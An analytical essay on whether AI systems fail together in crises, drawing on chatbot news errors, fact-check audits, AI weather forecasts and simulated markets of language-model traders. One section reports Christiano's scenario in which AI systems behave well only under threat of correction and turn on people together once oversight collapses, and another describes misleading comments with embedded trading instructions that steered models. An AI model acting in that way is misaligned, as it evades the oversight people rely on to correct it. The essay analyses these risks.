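Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, quotes both wrong answers in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT's answer was that the "confusion" came from sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity's answer was that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question, and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

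All four chatbots rely on language models whose training had ended before the raid, so without a web search none would have had the news. The difference between their answers seems to come from whether they searched. ChatGPT decides question by question whether to search. When the Tow Center at Columbia University asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT did search and answered correctly, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). The Tow Center blames the earlier failure on inconsistent decisions about when to search, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. A couple of hours after WIRED's test, Marcus found that the problem had apparently gone.

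Perplexity gave WIRED a different explanation. Its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it, which may have left it with old data. The two products may therefore have failed for different reasons but both relied on information from before the raid.

Both reasons could be related to how surprising the event was. A question about American troops seizing a foreign president sounds like a hoax, and a system that is good at spotting hoaxes might be more likely to dismiss it. If so, several chatbots would wrongly reject the events people most need to check. This is only a guess from one case.

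The case is mixed evidence that AI systems fail together. Two of the four chatbots made the same mistake, but a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If each chatbot had a 50% chance of being wrong and their errors were unrelated, the most likely outcome would be exactly two wrong answers, which would happen 37.5% of the time. Nobody had measured how often these four chatbots miss the same questions under ordinary conditions.

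The closest thing to a routine measurement came a month later. Over two weeks in February, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. With search on, the chatbots answered 88.1% correctly on average. Switching search off for the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. More than 70% of all errors came from finding no useful source or finding the wrong one.

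These figures don't show how often two chatbots missed the same question, but the Hindi results suggest that they sometimes did. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, and chatbots from all four companies in the study gave similar wrong answers. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language sources give 10–12%, and models that found those sources used their figures. Web search removes one shared cause of error, the age of the training data, but it can introduce another if every chatbot finds the same misleading page.

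### False stories in wartime

Several chatbots seem to have made the same mistake during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests 11 leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Six of the 11 repeated as fact the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran, six days after it first appeared online (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both run the story, so a chatbot that searched the web would have found it in outlets that are usually reliable.

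On its own, the fact that six out of 11 chatbots repeated the claim is weak evidence of shared failure. Across the June audit, the chatbots repeated false claims in 28.5% of their answers. If each had a 28.5% chance of repeating any given claim, independently of the others, six or more would repeat it about 6% of the time. But Talbot and Olson singled out this claim because chatbots repeated it most. Among ten claims, the number NewsGuard used in a later audit, there is about a 47% chance that at least one would be repeated by six or more chatbots by luck. The cause that Talbot and Olson traced is better evidence, since it would have reached many chatbots at once.

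They also attribute June's high failure rate to the amount of breaking news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for January 2026 too, but January was not a calm month to compare with June, because the Maduro raid happened then. The claims and the chatbots had also changed since June.

Chatbots also differed in other tests from the two wars with Iran. In June 2025, NPR (2025) showed several chatbots an image supposedly from the fighting. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said it was not, but both then attributed it to the wrong military operation. Claude said it couldn't authenticate the image. When a wider war began in February 2026, Tom's Guide put seven prompts to the three chatbots for *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war*, and one produced fake news.

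Later that year, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse but still rejected most of the false stories.

### One chatbot, many users

A single chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer during an emergency, which is a different problem from several chatbots failing together. Users of the social network X publicly ask xAI's Grok to check posts, but it does not always give them the same wrong answer. Factnameh reviewed Grok's replies during the 2026 war in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* and found that its answers in Persian and English were inconsistent. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* had found similar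 inconsistency in June 2025.

When answers are inconsistent, some users get the truth, but a user who asks once can't tell whether they did. A developer's fix, though, can reach every user at about the same time, as seems to have happened with ChatGPT on the day of the raid.

### The claims that no model got wrong

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact kept one of the more detailed records of such errors. From February 2026 its reporters put a neutral question about each claim they were checking to five models, just before publishing their own article. The five were three versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Six of these came after it had published its article, and the other 33 entries, one per claim, name the models that were wrong beforehand:

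| Models that were wrong | Claims |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 16 |
| 2 of 5 | 9 |
| 3 of 5 | 6 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 |
| All 5 | 0 |

Models from at least two companies were wrong on 15 of the 33 claims, and models from all three companies were wrong on five of those. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models all mistook an AI-generated image of the Earth for a real one from the Artemis II space mission. Sometimes models gave different wrong answers. Grok identified a photograph of a traffic jam in Armenia as people fleeing fuel shortages in Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

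The list allows a crude comparison between war and ordinary news. Six of the 33 claims were about images or footage supposedly from Iran or Israel, and models from more than one company were wrong on three of them (50%). The same was true of 12 of the other 27 (44%). The difference is too small to be meaningful with so few cases.

It is tempting to go further and calculate the error correlation between two of the models, but the list makes that impossible. Grok was wrong on 23 of the 33 claims, ChatGPT on nine, and both on five. Whether five is a lot depends on how many claims Full Fact asked about in total, including those that every model got right, and it did not publish that number. Here is the result for three possible totals:

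| Claims asked about | Both wrong, if unrelated | Both wrong, actual | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 6.3 | 5 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.32 |

The same 33 entries are therefore consistent with either a negative or a clear positive correlation between the two models' errors. Almost every collection of AI incidents has this problem, because people write up failures and seldom record correct answers. The problem is worse for news stories than for Full Fact's list, because a chatbot that correctly confirms a real event is not news, and a reporter who tries four chatbots may have no story unless one fails.

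The companies also disputed whether the test reflected what people use. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the channel meant for software developers and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its current chatbot consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. By then, though, Full Fact had probably published articles on many of the claims, and some models' answers improved once they could find those articles. Several models can be right or wrong together because they rely on the same source.

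### Weather models and broken records

Unlike incident lists, weather forecasting has a full record. Anyone can compare stored forecasts with what happened, on calm days as well as during disasters. In the last few years, AI models that learn to predict the weather from decades of reconstructed past conditions have come into use alongside the older physics-based models.

AI weather models make similar errors in routine forecasts. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with very different designs on 30 dates spread over the four seasons. The models shared about half of the variance in their errors one day ahead, and about 60% five days ahead. If the rest of each model's error is unrelated to the others', these figures are also the correlations between the models' errors. By the formula for effective votes, ten models would then be worth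 about 1.8 independent forecasts one day ahead and 1.6 five days ahead.

Any forecasters would share some of this error if they started from the same estimate of the current weather, as all ten models did, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in that estimate grow. Garg and colleagues left out physics-based models, so their figures cannot show whether AI models share more error with each other than with a physics model.

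The nearest thing to an emergency in these data is a broken record. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with HRES, the main physics model of the European forecasting centre ECMWF. They used forecasts for 2022 from one to ten days ahead, and counted a record whenever the temperature or wind over land passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that place and month:

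| Share of records missed | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 49% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 94% | 96% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 65% | 90% |
| All three AI models, lowest possible | 25% | 29% | 77% |
| All three AI models, highest possible | 70% | 65% | 90% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. The three AI models caught about 4%, 9% and 10% of the record winds. Even if no two models caught the same record, together they caught at most about 23%, so all three missed the same 77% or more. A forecaster who used two of these models to check the third would have learned almost nothing about most record winds.

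All three models also err in the same direction, forecasting too few records of every kind. An earlier study, *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both tended to forecast temperatures that were too low before heat waves in the United States, except in winter.

The likely cause is that developers train such models to minimize average squared error, which teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's high will be 36°C and a 20% chance that it will be 41°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 37°C, so any model trained this way will forecast no record. The models share this blind spot because they share a training goal, so a different design would not remove it.

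### Judging forecasts only by disasters

But whether the physics model does better in emergencies depends on how the forecasts are scored. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 99 were false alarms. Aurora forecast 38, of which 11 were false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues scored the models only on records that happened, HRES was generally best. When they used a score that also penalised false alarms, HRES was worst at longer ranges and Aurora was usually best. The forecasts of all four models contained roughly the same information about records.

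A review of AI incidents includes the emergencies a system missed but not the days when it correctly did nothing. A monitoring tool that raised an alarm every day would therefore look excellent in such a review. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If we judge forecasters only on the disasters that occurred, their best strategy is to always predict disaster.

Biegert and colleagues' "records" were also less novel for Aurora than the term suggests, because its training data included weather from 2018 to 2020, some of which went beyond the 1979–2017 extremes. The results come from one year, and a single heat wave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points on the map at once, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

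### Many runs of one weather model

Weather services usually run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions and look at the spread of forecasts, which makes weather forecasting a good test of many copies of one system. The all-models-wrong rate here is the share of records that were more extreme than every run predicted.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, calculated this for heat records over land in 2022, up to five days ahead:

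| Set of forecasts | Heat records hotter than every run |
|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | 39–45% |
| The same, after a statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% |

Three and a half days before the July 2022 heat wave peaked in London, every run of the physics model forecast temperatures that were too low.

These two AI models predict a range of outcomes instead of a single average, which probably explains why they did so much better than the three AI models above. Their probabilities for record heat were close to right, as records happened about 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as forecast. Garg and colleagues argue mathematically that all models that learn from data must underestimate record-breaking extremes. At least for heat in 2022, any such effect on these two models' probabilities was too small to matter.

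The physics model is one of the few cases in which somebody measured both routine agreement and behaviour in extremes. Its runs were too similar to each other even on ordinary days. Their spread was about two thirds of what it should have been at short range and 88% at five days. The runs also underestimated how often extreme heat would occur, especially record heat. Temperatures in the hottest tenth for the place and time of year occurred 1.14 times as often as the runs implied, and records occurred 1.48 times as often. The results from ordinary days gave reason to expect this underestimate, but not its size.

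Even a perfect set of forecasts would miss some records, because looking only at records selects days that turned out hotter than anyone could have expected. The corrected physics forecasts missed far fewer records, but they forecast records too often, and only about 72% as many occurred as they implied.

### Too few emergencies to count

Even a complete and accurate record of real emergencies would take a long time to show how often AI systems fail together. If two systems went through 20 emergencies without failing together, their true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 14%, because a rate that high would produce such a run about one time in 20. Asking more questions about each emergency helps less than one might expect, because a false story or failed search that affects one question about a war is likely to affect many.

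The systems also change between emergencies. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro apparently changed within hours, and developers could have altered any of the four products by the time the war with Iran began eight weeks later. A joint failure in one emergency therefore partly reflects versions that may no longer exist.

A test that runs every day, asks the same kind of question, and keeps every answer would help. The one by Suzgun and colleagues came close, but it ended on 22 February 2026, six days before the war began, so it recorded how the six chatbots did on ordinary news but not when the war started. The researchers retested the chatbots on one day, 6 April, with new questions from that day's news. Average accuracy was 86.9%, close to February's 88.1%. But that was a single day of general news, and an average cannot show whether the chatbots had begun to miss the same questions.

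## Why joint failure matters most in a crisis

Real emergencies are too rare, and records of them too patchy, to show whether AI models fail together more often in a crisis. The worry that they do therefore rests mostly on an argument. In a crisis, conditions differ from anything in the models' training data, and many people turn to a few models that read the same sources. These people have little time to check the answers, and they take agreement between models as confirmation. Losses then grow faster than the number of failures, and an enemy may have chosen the timing. Each step is plausible but open to objection, and some of the objections are strong.

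### Unfamiliar conditions

There is good evidence that each model errs more in unfamiliar conditions, and sometimes a tiny change is enough. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) had language models trade an asset after receiving a coloured signal about its value. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models acted on the signal in 98.5% of decisions. When the economists swapped the colours, that fell to 50.8%, and in 25% of decisions the models got the signals backwards. These are averages, so they don't show whether different models went wrong on the same decisions. But every language model learns from text in which red usually means danger, so the errors probably have a common cause.

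People are more likely to catch a chatbot's mistakes once they know they are in a crisis. Someone who trusts a chatbot about train times may well double-check what it says about a war. The wrong answers about the raid on Caracas came to light within hours, because journalists were already following the story. A jump in disagreement between models can also warn people that something has changed. But a new disease may look like a bad flu season for weeks before people are on guard.

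Many crises are also only partly new. For example, a record heat wave is a more extreme version of familiar weather, and some AI weather models gave nearly the right probabilities for the heat records of 2022.

### Many people, few models

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026 by the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group, examines how AI failures could spread between companies. It distinguishes concentration from correlation (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Concentration means many companies depend on one provider, model or data centre, so a single outage stops them all. Correlation means different products make similar mistakes because they learned from similar data or follow similar decision rules. A company can find concentration by tracing its suppliers. Correlation may come to light only when complaints, insurance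 claims or lawsuits pile up at many companies (Netzwoche, 2026, *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken*).

The report is based on interviews with 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Zurich is also an insurer with a commercial interest in how companies see these risks. Its own *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* lists correlated failures among the risks that are hardest to measure.

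In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They estimated how each model's trades responded to the gap, subtracted that response, and compared the residuals. The residuals of more capable models were more highly correlated, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. Averaging over any number of models could reduce the variance of the residuals from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010. By the formula for effective votes, an unlimited number of such models would be worth about two independent traders.

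However, the leftovers are not all mistakes, because they include any reaction to the trend or the analysts. Those reactions might be sensible, and more capable models may react more consistently. The result is good evidence that strong models behave alike, but weaker evidence that they make the same mistakes.

People also relied on a few common sources before AI. Thousands of newspapers took their foreign news from a handful of agencies, and most countries have one official weather forecast. Whether AI makes this worse depends on what people would otherwise have consulted.

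### Less time, and misleading agreement

In 2000 a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed the same release to three current language models that were managing a shareholding, and all three sold every share. People can't check much in 16 minutes. People who saw altered photographs for a fifteenth of a second were also fooled by changes that rarely mislead anyone who has time to look.

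But investors fell for the 2000 hoax without language models, and many crises unfold more slowly. A war or an epidemic lasts for months, which leaves time to check most decisions, though perhaps not the early ones.

Agreement between models is less reliable on novel cases. In the worked example, two models each err on 5% of routine cases and 40% of novel ones. When they agree on a yes/no question, they are wrong about once in 36 times on routine cases but more than once in three on novel ones. Someone who learned from routine cases to trust agreeing models would therefore trust them far too much on novel ones. Agreement also adds less information on novel cases, where it raises the odds that a model is right only from 1.5:1 to about 1.9:1, compared with 19:1 to about 35:1 on routine cases.

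Agreement between models still carries some information even then, and the remedy is simple in principle. An experienced editor treats two newspapers that quote one agency as a single report. People could learn to treat two models the same way, though they may not remember to in an emergency.

### Losses that outgrow the failures

Suppose ten towns each prepare for a flood using an AI forecast that is wrong 10% of the time, and a relief agency can rescue any two towns that prepared badly. If each town uses a different model and the errors are unrelated, the agency can nearly always help every town that needs it, and on average only 0.085 towns go without help. If all ten use the same model, one time in ten they all prepare badly and eight get no help. That averages 0.8 towns without help, more than nine times as many, even though the models are equally accurate and one town in ten prepares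 badly on average in both cases.

Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, makes the same point about companies whose staff all defer to one model. Their losses are low in a normal quarter and very high in a bad one, so almost no quarter has losses near the average. Hatmi offers an argument rather than measurements, but the arithmetic is sound.

Insurers face the same problem, since pooling risk works only if most customers don't claim at once. The St. Gallen and Zurich researchers suggest watching for rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions as early signs that AI losses are occurring together. According to a Reuters report that Cueto cites, by August 2026 insurers such as QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions.

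Joint failures are worse than scattered ones when back-up can absorb a few failures, but they are better when a single failure does all the damage. For example, if ten sites hold copies of one secret and a model guards each site, there is a 65% chance that the secret gets out when the models fail independently, each at a rate of 10%. If all ten sites use the same model and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 10%.

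### An enemy who picks the moment

A weakness that models share but rarely show hardly affects average losses, but an attacker can wait until it appears, or until a storm or an election keeps everyone busy. Wang and Saxena measured the decisions of real models, then simulated a stock market with 400 AI traders that decided the same way. One fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each trader sold its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrived at about the same time.

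Waiting for a crisis is also risky for the attacker. A developer may fix the weakness before then, and using it once reveals it to everyone. The attacker usually can't test the attack on the real target under crisis conditions, so it may fail. But as with altered images, these obstacles offer little protection against someone who can keep trying, for example by posting fake headlines every day.

### Christiano's scenario

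In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, combined several of these steps into one scenario, in which companies and governments gradually hand more work to AI systems. Some systems fail blatantly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. People fix the small failures, which prevents medium-sized ones. But as automation grows, society reaches a point where it could not recover if many systems failed at once.

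A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could make a few AI systems fail. Their failures could then put the other systems in situations even less like their training, causing them to fail too. Frightened people whose normal routines have broken down could make things worse.

Christiano adds a possibility that no benchmark of shared errors would detect. Some AI systems might behave well only because people would catch and correct them if they didn't. In a large enough breakdown, that reason disappears for all of them at once, and they could turn on people together without having any flaw in common. Unlike the cascade, this part of the scenario requires systems that seek power and judge when they can get away with it, and people disagree about how likely such systems are.

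The Flash Crash of May 2010 is a small example of a cascade. Automated trading programs that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from American share prices. Most of the loss reversed the same day, but Christiano fears that this kind of recovery will stop being possible. Exchanges responded by adding a pause in trading when a share moves too fast, much as Christiano expects people to learn from small failures. They designed the pause with an earlier kind of crash in mind, and it did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

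### What simulated markets show

Financial regulators have taken up the argument more than anyone else, though the statements cited here are all about what could happen. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market swings, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). That April the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress. After members of Parliament accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden replied in April 2026 that it was already simulating herding during sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

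The experimental evidence is mixed. Ross and colleagues built a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, so the AI traders' similar reasoning was an advantage in this setting.

All the AI traders then received the same eight comments, which claimed the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the gap in markets with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was harmless.

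The test has three limitations. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower figure, which makes them closer to a prompt injection than to a rumour. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the test doesn't show how a mixed market would react. And the traders in a market were never each given a different false story, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from believing a false story and how much from all believing the same one.

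Hansen and Lee found what seems to be the opposite. They used AI models to repeat a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset one after another. Each trader had a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see the earlier trades. In the two versions of the experiment, the professionals acted on their own signal in 46% and 51% of decisions, and the models in 61% and 97%. The professionals followed the crowd against their own signal in about 5% and 6% of decisions, while the models never did.

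Part of the reason is that the models overlooked useful information. In one version the price moves too slowly, because whoever sets it thinks there is probably no news, while a trader with a signal knows that there is. After four purchases and one sale, the price is 62. Each purchase is about 2.26 times as likely if the asset is worth 100 as it is if the asset is worth 0, so three more purchases than sales give odds of

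2.26³ ≈ 11.5 to 1

that it is worth 100. A bad private signal divides these odds by 7/3, which leaves about 5 to 1, or an expected value of 83. It therefore pays to buy even after bad news. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades, put the value at 30 and chose to sell.

When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, they herded in 47% of decisions. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0, and its standard deviation more than doubled. Trading firms have a strong incentive to give their models similar instructions, so the models' tendency to avoid herding may not hold in practice. The study also used older models.

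The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Hansen and Lee gave each trader an independent signal to test whether models copy one another, while Ross and colleagues gave all their traders the same commentary. Traders who ignore each other can still all sell on one fake headline. A third study, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), used a market in which buyers and sellers call out prices. Prices set by AI traders settled less reliably at the competitive level than prices set by people, but behaviour varied a lot between model families. That variety offers some protection if the firms in a real market choose different models.

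### The case for a shared adviser

Comparing a shared AI model with people who decide independently makes people look more reliable than they are in a panic, when they copy their neighbours as well as the experts. Bank runs can happen without AI. If the alternative to one shared model is a crowd reacting to the same rumour, the crowd's errors are also correlated, and they may be more frequent.

A shared adviser can also coordinate people's choices. If every driver fleeing a fire independently picks the motorway, it jams. A system that advises them all can send a third of them along the coast road. It has to be designed to do this, because a model that answers each driver separately may send them all the same way.

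Even if the people really are independent, a shared model can do better by being more accurate. The table returns to the ten towns and the relief agency that can rescue two of them. It compares ten separate human forecasters, whose errors are unrelated, with one model that all the towns use:

| Error rate of each forecaster | Towns left without help, on average | Highest error rate at which the shared model does as well |
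|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.013 | 0.16% |
| 10% | 0.085 | 1.1% |
| 20% | 0.48 | 6.0% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 15% |
| 40% | 2.1 | 26% |

When forecasters are good, the shared model must be about thirty times as accurate to make up for errors happening together, but when they are wrong 30% of the time, it only has to halve their error rate. Independence is therefore worth more in calm conditions, when back-up can absorb the few errors that occur, than in a crisis that confuses everyone. This seems to me the strongest point against the argument that joint failure matters most in a crisis.

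The argument for relying on the more accurate model applies only if that model keeps its lead in a crisis. A model that errs on 1% of ordinary cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones would be the better choice on most days, but during a flood it would be worse than ten forecasters who are wrong 30% of the time. Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model will keep its lead in a crisis.

### What independent judgment would take

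Giving AI traders unrelated information may do more to prevent joint failure than the more obvious safeguard of using a second company's model. Ross and colleagues split the remaining variation in each trader's behaviour into a part that comes from its model family, a part that comes from circumstances all traders share, and a part of its own. If, for illustration, these account for 20%, 40% and 40% of the variance, two traders from one family have a correlation of 0.6. Switching one of them to another family lowers it to 0.4, while keeping the family but giving the two traders unrelated information lowers it to 0.2. With other shares the ranking could change, but switching models does not remove the part that comes from shared circumstances.

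Experiments suggest that giving AI systems separate information prevents some joint failures. In Zinner's experiment, the number of tasks that all eight AI systems failed rose by half when they shared one corrupted input, so separate inputs would not have prevented most of those failures. The sources also have to be actually separate, since two websites that repeat one press release are one source. Wang and Saxena checked 15 published designs for AI trading systems and found none that both traced where a piece of news came from and looked for a second source before acting on it.

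A person who is meant to check a model should write down a view before seeing the model's, because seeing others' choices can lead people to ignore their own information. In the 2009 experiment, finance professionals could see what others had done. In the version where acting on one's own signal was always best, they still chose the same action whatever their signal in 31% of decisions. An AI's answer is not the same as a list of trades, and it may well be better than the person's own guess, so a difference between the two should prompt someone to look again, not decide which is right. Writing down a view takes a minute or two, which an organisation may not have in an emergency, so it needs to be a habit by then.

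An organisation that collects the written views over a year can also see how often the person and the model were each right, including the days when both were. Lists of AI incidents lack this record. With it, the organisation can calculate how strongly the person's errors and the model's errors are correlated on ordinary days, and compare that with what happens on a bad day.

Tests on ordinary cases would have missed the worst results in these experiments. The models that traded in the right direction every time with harmless commentary did so between 42% and 68% of the time when the commentary was misleading. Swapping two colours halved the share of correct decisions. A useful stress test gives all the models the same bad input, then gives each a different one, and counts the cases that every model gets wrong. But this test covers only the bad inputs that someone has thought of.

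Some safeguards work without predicting which input will cause a failure. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 AI traders that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. An automatic freeze on orders and a fixed limit on losses, both outside the model, eliminated both the extra drop and the crash caused by the fake headline. None of the 15 designs included a freeze that works without waiting for the model. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either a way to switch off their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

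The St. Gallen and Zurich researchers recommend testing whether staff can override the AI, switch to another system and keep essential work going with no AI at all. A drill with the AI switched off is demanding because people have to keep up skills they rarely use, but it works however the models fail.
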